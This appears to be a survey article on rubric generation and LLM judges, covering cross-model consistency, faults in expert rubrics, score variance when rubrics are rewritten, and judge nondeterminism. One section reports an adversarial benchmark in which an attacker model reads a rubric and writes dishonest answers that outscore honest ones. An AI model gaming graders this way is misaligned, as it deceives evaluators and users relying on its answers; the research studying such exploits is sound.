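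Siro and colleagues tested each model's consistency by having it apply its own criteria twice, once with sample scores in the prompt and once without. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.89 for dialogue, 0.82 for instructions and news, and 0.53 for biomedical summaries. Mixtral's correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.95. The lowest correlation was 0.25, for GPT-4o-mini on biomedical summaries. The models were fairly consistent outside biomedicine, but this test measures sensitivity to the prompt, not variation between identical runs.

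Agreement between models depended heavily on what they were grading. When several models applied Llama 3.3's criteria to dialogue, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.73 and 0.81 for every criterion. With GPT-4o's criteria, it ranged from 0.39 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. On biomedical summaries, alpha never exceeded 0.18 for either model's criteria, and it was negative for several, meaning the models agreed less than they would by chance.

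The biomedical result may be due to the models lacking the knowledge to judge biomedical accuracy under any rubric, rather than to the criteria. Even under the human criteria, the models' scores for those summaries correlated with expert scores at only −0.09 to 0.30, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for dialogue.

In GER-Eval, the criteria for dialogue transferred fairly well between models. Chen and colleagues take the study as evidence that writing a rubric once and applying it with any model is unsound, which is too strong a conclusion for dialogue. The study's five models also date from 2024, and newer ones can agree closely even on medical questions. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had several recent models apply physicians' criteria to the same answers and found a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88 between them. Those criteria were specific to each conversation, so the improvement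 could come from the rubrics as well as the models. An evaluator who plans to change judges should still check that the new one applies the criteria the same way.

### When analysts chose blind

All the results so far use the human rubric as the standard. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) instead asked professionals which rubric they would rather use. Their system writes rubrics for financial research and gives the generator much more help than the RubricBench methods did.

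Experts first write general guidance on evidence, calculation and point allocation. For each question, a writer agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol searches the web and runs code to find the values a correct answer should contain. It may use only sources from before a stated cutoff date. A reviewer agent running on Claude Opus 5 then reopens every source and recalculates every value. If the rubric still fails the system's checks, a person steps in.

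The research matters because a generator can identify which figure to ask for without having the correct value. Lee and colleagues measured how many criteria in expert rubrics had a match in the generated ones, once by requirement alone and once by both requirement and expected value. The baseline is a single call to the same writer model.

| Benchmark | Single call: requirement | Single call: with value | FinAutoRubric: requirement | FinAutoRubric: with value |
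|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 65.1% | 32.5% | 77.7% | 60.8% |
| FrontierFinance | 46.7% | 32.9% | 44.6% | 40.7% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 87.8% | 46.4% | 93.5% | 80.8% |

On Finance Agent Benchmark, for example, the single call found almost nine in ten of the experts' requirements but gave the expected value for fewer than half. A judge without that value may accept any plausible number. Listing more topics doesn't solve this. A method called Qworld matched up to 94% of the requirements, but its rankings of answers agreed less with the experts' rankings than those of any other method tested.

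FinAutoRubric was better at ordering answers than at reproducing the expert scores. Its rankings agreed with those from expert rubrics at a Kendall's tau of 0.51 to 0.68, depending on the benchmark, but its scores for individual answers differed from the expert scores by 19 to 22 points on average.

In the blind review, three analysts each compared the expert and generated rubrics for the same 45 questions, 15 from each benchmark. They saw neither the source of a rubric nor a reference answer. They preferred the generated rubric in 107 of the 135 comparisons and the expert rubric in 21, with 7 ties. Each analyst preferred the generated rubrics by a clear margin.

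The preference for generated rubrics was strongest on FrontierFinance, with 42 choices to 2. The analysts objected that the expert rubrics gave points for facts not requested in the question. FinAutoRubric's rankings also agreed least with the experts' on FrontierFinance, so low agreement with an expert rubric doesn't always mean the generated one is worse.

The analysts found real faults in the generated rubrics too. One rubric gave half its points for a new chief executive's name and start date, although most of the question was about how the share price reacted. Other objections reflected taste. One analyst wanted credit for every step of a calculation, while another thought this rewarded answers that stopped halfway and were useless to the client.

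One reason for caution is that the analysts were in-house, and so not independent of the team that built the system. Another is that the generated rubrics used fractional points and the expert ones whole numbers, so an analyst could tell the two kinds apart even without knowing which was which. Most importantly, an analyst's choice of a rubric doesn't show that it produces accurate grades. In a small test against human grades, FinAutoRubric ordered 22 of 26 pairs of answers correctly, compared with 16 of 27 for the single call, but the difference could be due to chance with so few pairs.

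These results are consistent with RubricBench. FinAutoRubric had expert guidance, access to sources and a second model to check its work, and most of its questions depended on facts that an agent could look up. The generators in RubricBench had to infer unstated expectations, mostly from the request alone. CheckEval's lead in matching human criteria fits this pattern, since it also began with general advice from people.

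### Faults in expert rubrics

Three of the 45 expert rubrics in the blind review contained factual errors. One stated that revenue had fallen in two of Intel's divisions in 2024, when it had grown in both. Another used a third-quarter figure for Tesla's fourth quarter. The third subtracted costs from a measure of Shake Shack's profit that excludes them. One analyst still preferred the Shake Shack rubric because of how it distributed its points, so a preference for a rubric is weak evidence that it is accurate.

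Tkachenko and colleagues found problems with expert rubrics when choosing some as a standard for Rubricon. They dropped the chemistry section of ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, because some criteria were vague or hedged and the required numerical precision was inconsistent. They also found that HealthBench's expert-written answers did not score highly under its own expert-written rubrics, so a high-scoring reply can differ from one a physician would actually write. This doesn't prove that the rubrics are wrong, because a physician may write a short, useful reply while the rubric lists everything an ideal reply could contain.

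Rubrics written by experts can also have gaps. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that HealthBench was less able to distinguish some types of error, even though physicians wrote about 86% of its criteria for individual questions.

Dixit and Hosseini looked for such faults systematically in HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 physician-written criteria for 525 conversations. They asked five models to label the faults. By majority vote, 55.9% of the criteria had the wrong aim or were needlessly strict, and 89.1% of the conversations lacked a criterion for something that the prompt implied. These rates are rough estimates at best, because the models agreed only weakly on which criteria were faulty (average kappa was 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the type of fault) and no physician checked the labels.

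The evidence is firmer on criteria that bundle several requirements. Suppose a criterion worth 6 points requires an answer to mention at least one of three warning signs. An answer that mentions one gets all 6 points. If the evaluator splits the criterion into three worth 2 points each, the same answer gets 2. But if the original criterion requires all three signs, splitting it raises the score of an answer that mentions two from 0 to 4.

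Dixit and Hosseini split the real criteria in this way and graded the same answers again. In the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting the "all" criteria raised them by about 19. Across all conversations, the scores of six models fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and the models' ranking did not change. Whether to split a criterion may look like a matter of style, but it can change a score considerably. The original wording isn't necessarily a mistake, since the physician may have wanted only one warning sign.

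The weights can be questionable as well. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, compared them with a panel's votes on whether each criterion was essential. They used the content validity ratio, a measure from 1975:

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the size of the panel and nₑ is the number of members who call the criterion essential. The ratio is 0.6 if four of five members call it essential and −0.6 if only one does. In 10 of 48 expert rubrics, criteria with higher weights tended to have lower ratios, so an answer could miss what the panel thought most important and still score well.

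However, GPT-5.5 played all five experts on the panel. The result therefore shows that a model and the human experts disagreed about importance in about a fifth of the rubrics, and real specialists would have to decide which was right. RubricBench gives some reason to doubt the model, since the rubric generators it tested often overlooked what people considered essential.

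## How much do scores move when the rubric is written again?

A generator's rubrics can vary from run to run, as well as differ from an expert's. To measure this variation, Gerek and colleagues at the software company Faros AI had their agent rewrite the rubrics for 100 coding tasks and graded the same patches with each version. On a scale from 0 to 1, a patch's score changed by about 0.11 on average from one rubric to the next. Rewriting the rubric spread the scores about four times as widely as repeating the judging did.

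### The generator, the judge and their errors

The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, and most of the patches come from 15 coding systems on its public leaderboard. The generator is an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It follows the method that Raghavendra and colleagues introduced, with two main changes. Its instructions ask for criteria that any correct patch could meet, and they suggest a length based on the developers' own fix:

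N = min(60, round(8 + L/12))

Here N is the number of criteria and L is the number of lines that the fix adds or removes. For a 24-line fix, the target is 10 criteria. The agent gets no other information about the fix, and its copy of the repository has no version history where it could find the fix.

The judge, GPT-5.4, receives the bug report, the patch and the criteria. It has no tools and can't see the rest of the repository.

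Gerek and colleagues separate errors in choosing criteria, which they call item-sampling error, from errors in verdicts, which they call rating error. The rubric for one Django bug had an item-sampling error because two of its criteria described the developers' own mechanism instead of what the bug report required, and a correct patch could work differently. Another Django bug needed a change to one default setting, and four systems submitted patches that made only this change. Three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24, because the judge gave different verdicts on criteria that the same line of code should have decided. At least one set of verdicts must contain rating errors.

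### Same patches, new rubrics

For each of the 100 tasks, Gerek and colleagues chose four patches: the developers' fix and the submissions with the lowest, median and highest original scores. To measure judge variance, they had GPT-5.4 grade each patch five times under one rubric. To measure rubric variance, they had the agent write three rubrics per task, averaged five gradings of each patch under each rubric, and compared the patch's three averages. Averaging left little judge variance in this comparison.

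| Measure | Same rubric, judged again | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.0200 | 0.0814 |
| Kendall's tau between rankings of the four patches | 0.960 | 0.732 to 0.750 |
| Tasks with an identical ranking | 63 of 100 across all five runs | 33 to 37 of 100 for each pair of rubrics |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.96 means two rankings disagree on one pair of patches in 50, and a tau of 0.74 means they disagree on about one pair in eight. The four patches were also relatively easy to rank, since they included the highest and lowest scorers. Across all 1,451 submissions for these tasks, tau between rubrics was only about 0.67. The judge graded each submission once per rubric, so some of that disagreement comes from judge variance.

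The judge's scores varied less. It gave 275 of the 400 patches the same score on all five runs, and its verdict changed for 4.8% of patch-criterion pairs. Its scores varied more on mediocre patches, with a standard deviation of 0.034 for patches that had originally scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.012 for those that had scored at least 0.8.

The agent wrote different requirements each time, but an evaluator could easily miss this because the rubrics' length and emphasis hardly changed. The three sets averaged 10.42, 10.47 and 10.44 criteria per rubric. The average share of weight under each of the four headings, such as unnecessary edits or behaviour at run time, differed by at most 0.005 between sets.

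### Why the average barely moved

Although the rankings changed, the three sets of rubrics separated passing patches from failing ones about equally well. On the 77 tasks that had both kinds of patch, their average AUROCs were 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818. These differences are small enough to be due to the choice of tasks.

One reason is that AUROC only compares passing patches with failing ones, while Kendall's tau compares every pair. Suppose patches A and B pass the tests while C and D fail. One rubric ranks them A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Both put every passing patch above every failing one, so AUROC is 1 for both. But the rankings disagree on two of the six pairs, so tau is only 0.33.

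The other reason is that changes on different tasks cancel out, since a new rubric may separate the patches better on one task and worse on another. The AUROC values for individual tasks correlated at only 0.58 to 0.74 between sets of rubrics, so which tasks the method did well on depended partly on chance.

A rough calculation shows how strong this cancellation is. The margin of error that Gerek and colleagues report for the whole benchmark implies that AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.21 across tasks. With a correlation of 0.66, the typical change on one task is

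0.21 × √(2 × (1 − 0.66)) ≈ 0.17

If the changes on different tasks are independent, the typical change in the average over 77 tasks is 0.17/√77, or about 0.02. The largest difference between any two of the three averages was 0.024, close to this estimate.

A stable average is therefore reassuring when choosing an evaluation method, but it gives little reason to trust a single score when deciding whether to reject a patch. Even with a stable average, two coding systems with similar average scores could swap places on a leaderboard under new rubrics.

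### More reasoning made the judge less consistent

GPT-5.4 gave its verdicts without reasoning first. When Gerek and colleagues set its reasoning effort to medium, it used about ten times as many output tokens and its results were less consistent between runs. The standard deviation rose from 0.020 to 0.030, the share of verdicts that changed rose from 4.8% to 6.9%, and tau fell from 0.960 to 0.923. Judge variance was still well below rubric variance.

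The setting also changed the scores themselves. For 107 of the 400 patches, the average over five runs shifted by more than 0.10, which is about as much as a new rubric typically changes a score. The study doesn't show which setting was more accurate. The extra reasoning may have corrected some verdicts while making others less predictable. An evaluator who changes the setting during a project can't compare the earlier scores with the later ones.

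### Agreement with the tests

Gerek and colleagues checked whether the scores measure anything useful by comparing them with test results for 7,291 patches on all 500 tasks, using one rubric per task. Passing patches had an average score of 0.836, and failing ones 0.513. On the 400 tasks with both passing and failing patches, the average AUROC was 0.826, with a 95% interval of 0.805 to 0.847. The interval includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but not from writing new rubrics or repeating the judging.

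AUROC also varied widely between tasks. The scores separated passing and failing patches perfectly on 109 tasks and did no better than chance on 35. An automated search had tuned the generator's instructions on test results from 85 of the tasks, but this doesn't explain the good average, since AUROC was higher on the other tasks (0.838) than on those 85 (0.760).

Flaws in the rubric caused some disagreements. A patch for the astronomy library Astropy scored 0.943 even though a stray line of code prevented the program from loading. The rubric had no criterion for whether the code was valid. The developers' own fixes averaged only 0.814, and 9.4% of them scored below 0.5. This suggests that some rubrics included criteria the task didn't require, although judging errors and flaws in the fixes could also contribute.

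In other cases the tests were at fault. Nine patches for a Django date bug scored 1.0 on the rubric but failed the tests, which required the exact text "0-0-0" even though the bug report never mentioned it. An AUROC of 0.826 therefore measures agreement with imperfect tests, so even a perfect rubric might not reach 1.

### Questions that have no honest answer

A change of 0.11 may be harmless if the better answer still wins. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, studied a case in which it can be decisive, because an attacker writes an answer specifically to exploit the rubric. Their benchmark has 169 tasks, each with a question and a small packet of evidence. The question demands a conclusion that the evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. Each test has four steps:

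1. The generator writes a rubric from the question and the evidence. Its prompt doesn't hint that the question may be unanswerable.
2. The attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer that should score as high as possible, whether or not it is honest.
3. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score the attacker's answer and a prepared honest answer, without being told which is which.
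4. The oracle, also Opus 5, checks the attacker's answer against a certificate, a list of what an honest answer must say and which claims the evidence doesn't support. The generator never sees this list.

The attack succeeds if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and the oracle finds that it violates the certificate.

One question requires a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence packet reports no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain results for hospital patients, so it doesn't support any figure. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. But a lack of trials doesn't show that the probability is zero. The attacker answered "0.0%" and scored 100 out of 100, while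 the honest answer, which said the packet gave no basis for an estimate, scored 36.

Qin and colleagues tested 11 rubric generators on 150 of the tasks. The attack succeeded on 8% of tasks when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rubrics, 10% to 11% with three GPT-5.6 models, 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and 26% with GPT-5.4-mini. Its successes were concentrated in a few kinds of task. With rubrics from three Claude models, it succeeded on 52% to 60% of the questions with insufficient evidence but on none of those with a false premise.

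These rates apply to a deliberate attack and may be much lower in ordinary use. In a small trial without an attacker, a model wrote five answers to each of 18 questions, and the judge picked the best using a rubric from Opus. For five questions, every answer violated the certificate. For each of the other 13, the judge picked an honest answer.

### New draws on the hardest tasks

Qin and colleagues had three generators write new rubrics for 45 especially hard tasks and ran the attack on each one to see how much the results depended on a particular rubric.

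| Generator | New rubrics per task | Success rate, original rubric | Average success rate, new rubrics | Tasks with mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 71% | 63.3% | 27 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 96% | 81.5% | 7 of 45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 98% | 82.2% | 12 of 45 |

An outcome is mixed if the attack succeeded against some of the new rubrics and failed against others. For Opus 4.8, 60% of the tasks had mixed outcomes, so the result from a single rubric would often have been misleading.

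The average success rates fell by 8 to 16 points, but this doesn't mean that the new rubrics were better. The hard tasks were those on which the attack had beaten at least two of three reference generators, which favours tasks where the generators happened to write bad rubrics. Suppose each of three generators has a 50% chance of writing a rubric that fails on every task. Among the tasks on which at least two fail, the average failure rate is 75%. When the generators write new rubrics for those tasks, the rate returns to 50%, although the generators haven't changed. Selection could explain much of the fall if the reference generators were the three in the table, as their high original rates suggest.

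There is also a ceiling effect, because Haiku's original rubrics failed on 44 of the 45 tasks, so a rerun could add only one failure but remove many. Random changes would almost certainly lower a rate that high. Qin and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 42% would also fall. They had Sol write two more rubrics for each of 20 of the tasks. The attack succeeded on seven of these tasks with the original rubrics, and on seven and six with the two new sets.

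The counts of mixed outcomes aren't directly comparable either, because Opus had six rubrics per task and the other two generators had three. If an attack succeeds against 80% of a generator's rubrics for a task, the chance of a mixed outcome is 48% with three rubrics and 74% with six. Qin and colleagues' comparison of a single rubric on a mixed task to a coin flip is too strong, because a task on which five of six attacks succeed also counts as mixed.

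Some outcomes would have changed even with the same rubrics. When Qin and colleagues rescored 22 tasks without changing the rubrics, three outcomes flipped. For Sol, three of the 20 tasks had mixed outcomes across three different rubrics, which is only a slightly higher rate. Opus 4.8's rubrics therefore can't explain all 27 of its mixed tasks.

The prepared honest answers allow a cleaner comparison because their text never changes. On the 20 tasks with repeated rubrics from Sol, a new rubric moved the honest answer's score about twice as much as repeated scoring did. This ratio is smaller than the factor of four for coding patches and much less certain. Qin and colleagues made the comparison after seeing the data. The ratio was between 2.8 and 5.0 on the first ten tasks and shrank when they added ten more.

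### Changing only the oracle

The choice of oracle affected the success rate more than new rubrics did. Qin and colleagues took 45 rubrics by Opus 5, with attack answers written by GPT-5.5, and kept the rubrics, answers, certificates and judge scores fixed. They then had three models act as the oracle:

| Oracle | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 | 66.7% |
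| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 45 | 75.6% |

The other two oracles flagged all 15 answers that Opus 5 flagged, so they apparently applied a stricter standard. It is unclear which standard is right. Opus 5 agreed with one of the benchmark's authors on 38 of 40 answers in an earlier check, but that check used different answers. Sol also rejected three of the prepared honest answers. Inspection showed that these did not meet every written requirement in their certificates, so the rejections may have been correct.

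The success rates of 8% to 26% all depend on Opus 5 as the oracle, and another oracle might have produced much higher rates. It might also have changed the generators' ranking, which Qin and colleagues did not test. Writing more rubrics per task would estimate the rate under one oracle more precisely, but it would not establish which answers are dishonest.

Opus 5 judged the same 45 attack answers twice, through different interfaces, and found 15 violations each time. But four of its verdicts changed, two in each direction.

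### Other domains and generators

A few other studies have also had rubrics written more than once. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.1 write five sets of rubrics for 200 tasks that test whether AI agents use tools safely. Programs check nearly all of the criteria, so the judge adds little variance. A task's score differed between two sets by an average of 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is 6% of the scale, compared with 11% for coding patches. But the scores had less room to vary, because each was an average over eight attempts at the task and the rubrics followed a fixed template with fixed weights for its main headings.

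Loye and colleagues also had people correct one set of GPT-5.1's rubrics. The corrections changed the scores by 0.11 on average, about as much as writing the rubrics again did. Averaging over tasks reduced the variation less than it did for the coding patches. On the 50 harmless tasks, the average score ranged from 0.47 to 0.57 across the five sets of rubrics.

Averages were steadier in *Auto-Rubric* (2025), which describes a method for deriving rubrics from human preferences. Across five complete reruns, each with a different sample of the preference data, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points on four benchmarks. Like AUROC, average accuracy doesn't measure how many individual decisions changed between runs.

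For image generation and editing, *RubricRM* (2026) compares rubrics instead of scores. The criteria in five rubrics for the same instruction had an average similarity of 0.76 for generation and 0.80 for editing. Generation rubrics for different instructions of the same type already had a similarity of about 0.60, so the 0.76 is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks.

The factor of four comes from one generator and one judge working on Python bugs, and two-thirds of the developers' fixes in the benchmark change ten lines or fewer. Rubrics could vary more for larger tasks, which probably have more requirements to choose from, and might vary less with a newer generator. For written answers such as legal memos or medical advice, the closest estimate is the uncertain factor of two from Qin and colleagues. None of these studies had several experts independently write rubrics for the same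 task, so it isn't known whether a standard deviation of 0.08 is large compared with the variation that experts' rubrics would produce.

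## Why does the same judge give different verdicts on the same answer, and how often?

When Gerek and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the same patches five times with the same rubrics, 4.8% of its verdicts changed. This rate differs widely among other judges. When choosing the better of two answers, one recent model gave a different verdict about once in 800 reruns, while another changed the outcome on a fifth of the prompts. Some of this variation is deliberate, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The rest comes from how servers do arithmetic and sometimes from a provider replacing the model.

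### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first computes a number called a logit for every token that could come next, then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the evaluator can often set. At a temperature of 1, the model draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token more strongly, and at zero the model always picks the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding.

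Suppose a judge must decide whether "before the weekend" meets a criterion that asks for a definite date, and its logit for "met" is 0.4 higher than its logit for "not met". At a temperature of 1, it answers "met" 60% of the time. If p is the probability of "met", two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 48% here. At a temperature of 0.2, the judge answers "met" 88% of the time, and two runs disagree 21% of the time. For a clear criterion with a 99% chance of "met", two runs disagree only 2% of the time even at a temperature of 1.

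*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how much of the variation disappears at temperature zero. Two small OpenAI models compared the same 29 pairs of answers, 50 times each at temperature 1 and 10 times each at temperature zero. The average share of runs that went against a judge's majority verdict fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which still split evenly on one pair. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the servers. But the main experiment showed the two answers in random order, and if the runs at temperature zero did the same, a preference for one position could explain some of the variation.

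### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee a repeat

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Many language models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which can't represent any number between 1 and about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate the problem by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders:

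- 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

A model's logits come from a huge number of such sums. But rounding alone doesn't explain why a rerun differs, because a chip that repeats exactly the same calculation normally adds the numbers in the same order. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical results.

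On a busy server, a user can send the same prompt twice and receive different outputs because of what other users were sending, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. The server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch size depends on traffic. The software splits long sums into different pieces for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition and can change the result.

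Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 replies to one prompt at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, which all shared the same first 102 tokens. When the software added numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies matched.

Such small errors change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs produced the same text until greedy decoding chose a different next word in each. The first run chose "know", which had a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". The second chose "have", which had a probability of 46.65% against 46.64% for "know".

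*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns the probability that an answer meets a criterion. When Jev graded the same set of chemistry answers five times, most of the probabilities changed slightly, but in two of the three prompt formats only about 3% of the verdicts changed. The verdicts that changed all had an average probability of "met" between 40% and 60%.

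### How reasoning magnifies a small difference

Many judges write an explanation before they give a verdict. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a single different word can change the rest of the explanation. In one run, a judge might begin by noting that the weekend starts on Saturday and conclude that the email sets a deadline. In another, the same judge might begin by noting that the email names no day and conclude that it doesn't set one.

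Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of such differences by running small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On 500 mathematics problems, the length of a reasoning model's answer to the same problem had an average standard deviation of 2,774 tokens across the 12 set-ups. For a model of similar size that doesn't reason at length, the average was 53 tokens.

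The effect of reasoning on accuracy was less clear. On the same problems, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.0 percentage points for the reasoning model and 0.8 for the other. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it was 9.2 points for the reasoning model and 1.7 for the other, but that test has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points. Reasoning made the texts diverge much more, but the final answers often stayed the same. These were small models from 2024 and early 2025 solving mathematics problems, so the figures don't apply directly to judges, but they fit the earlier result that GPT-5.4 graded patches less consistently when it reasoned first.

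### When the provider changes the model

Evaluators often request a hosted model by a general name, such as one ending in "latest". The provider can switch that name to a newer version at any time, so a rerun may use a different judge without the evaluator noticing. The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested "jev-latest" and didn't record which version replied. In a check on the same day, version 1.13.0 answered all 2,250 requests, but nobody can confirm that the main runs used it too.

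An unnoticed upgrade to the judge could change how it ranks models. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, judge the same answers from ten models. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.78, meaning they put about 5 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Recording the judge's version doesn't always make a rerun possible. Ayyagari had planned a similar comparison for Gemini, but the platform withdrew the older version during the study.

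### How often verdicts change

Four studies give a rough range for how often a judge changes its verdict on the same answer. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. For each of 500 prompts, GPT-4.1 compared two fixed answers, one from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini. It saw each pair in both orders and each time chose one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Yorke averaged the two verdicts to decide whether the prompt was a win, a loss or a tie for GPT-4.1 mini. All the main runs used a temperature of zero and the same model version, and ran on the same day.

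Three runs with the same setup gave GPT-4.1 mini overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between one run and another.

Yorke also ran the same set-up in May and August without pinning the model version. About 19% of the outcomes changed between those runs, no more than between the same-day runs. If the provider updated the model in those three months, the update had little visible effect.

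Ayyagari had four judges compare answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer. Each judge repeated every comparison ten times at temperature zero. All four ran on the same cloud platform, which reported the same version of each model throughout.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each on several tasks, with random sampling on. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations or calls a tie, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

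In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) used Gemini 3.8 Flash to grade scans of 435 handwritten geometry papers from a Belgian engineering entrance exam. The model marked each paper against 28 yes-or-no criteria, and a program added up the points. The researchers repeated the grading four times.

These studies don't all count changes the same way. The more runs a study includes, the more verdicts change at least once. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, changed 4.9% of its Arena-Hard verdicts between two runs, but 12.5% at least once over ten runs. The table therefore gives the share of results that differ between two runs.

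| Study | Judge | What it decides | Differs between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayyagari | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Better of two answers | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| Schaus and Ronval | Gemini 3.8 Flash | One yes-or-no criterion | 1.6% |
| Yorke | GPT-4.1, verdict only | Better of two answers | 2.0% to 7.0% |
| Ayyagari | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Better of two answers | 4.9% to 5.3% |
| Ayyagari | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Better of two answers | 5.2% to 9.7% |
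| Yorke | GPT-4.1, reasoning first | Better of two answers | 17.7% to 21.2% |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen3-32B | Better of two conversations | at least 26% |

The last figure follows from the 61.3%. In each of the other 38.7% of cases, at least two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree, and two-thirds of 38.7% is about 26%.

### Close calls change most

Within a benchmark, most verdict changes occur in a minority of cases. Yorke used a separate run to measure how strongly GPT-4.1 preferred one answer, then checked how often the outcome changed between other runs. It changed on 43.4% of the prompts that were exact ties in the separate run, and on about 5% of those with the strongest preferences. Ayyagari found that Gemini's verdict never changed on 87.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons. On the remaining 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

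The choice of test cases can make the same judge look consistent or inconsistent. In a pilot with 80 prompts, Ayyagari had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare two related Gemini models, and 2.9% of its verdicts differed between runs. In the main study, which compared each model's answer with one from a 2023 version of GPT-4, the figure was 0.13%. Most of those comparisons were probably easier, but the pilot also collected verdicts in a different format, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

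Yagubyan chose closely matched pairs of answers. When the judges scored the answers separately, the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On average, 13.6% of the runs on a pair went against the judge's majority verdict, but the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. On about a quarter of the pairs, more than 20% of the runs went against the majority.

The 13.6% measures how often a run differs from the majority verdict. That isn't quite the same as how often a verdict would change on a rerun, which Yagubyan concludes is about one comparison in seven. If 20% of the runs on a pair go against the majority and there are no ties, two runs disagree 32% of the time.

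A single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. A majority of three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 runs on average. Three runs were enough to reach 95% for the 14 easier pairs, but the 15 harder pairs needed 15 runs to reach even 90%, and 50 runs were not enough for 95%.

If a judge picks answer A in 90% of runs, a majority vote of three runs picks A 97% of the time. If it picks A in only 60% of runs, even a majority vote of 11 runs picks A only 75% of the time.

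### The form of the verdict

Yorke also asked GPT-4.1 for the verdict alone, without any reasoning. Depending on the rest of the instructions, 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changed between runs, compared with 17.7% to 21.2% when the judge reasoned first. The mechanism described above would predict this difference, because a judge that writes only a label has no explanation that can diverge.

The judge was steadier without the reasoning, but Yorke had no verdicts known to be correct to compare with, so it is unclear which version was more accurate. With the standard criteria, removing the reasoning raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5% and lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by 4.1 points. The shorter instructions also dropped a request that the judge write its own answer first, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause of these differences.

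Explanations can't account for the differences between Ayyagari's judges either, because all four explained their choice before giving it. Sonnet 4.5 still changed its verdicts about 40 times as often as Haiku 4.5 did, and the study doesn't establish why. The platform may sometimes have returned a stored reply instead of running the judge again, in which case the true rates of changed verdicts would be higher.

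Judges tend to give consistent verdicts on specific yes-or-no criteria. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers to software questions five times each. It gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the 510 criteria. In the geometry exam, 97.1% of the verdicts were the same in all four runs. The least consistent criteria, at 88.3% and 91.5%, were about whether a student's written proof was sufficient. Criteria about equations, coordinates or exact values usually reached 96% or more.

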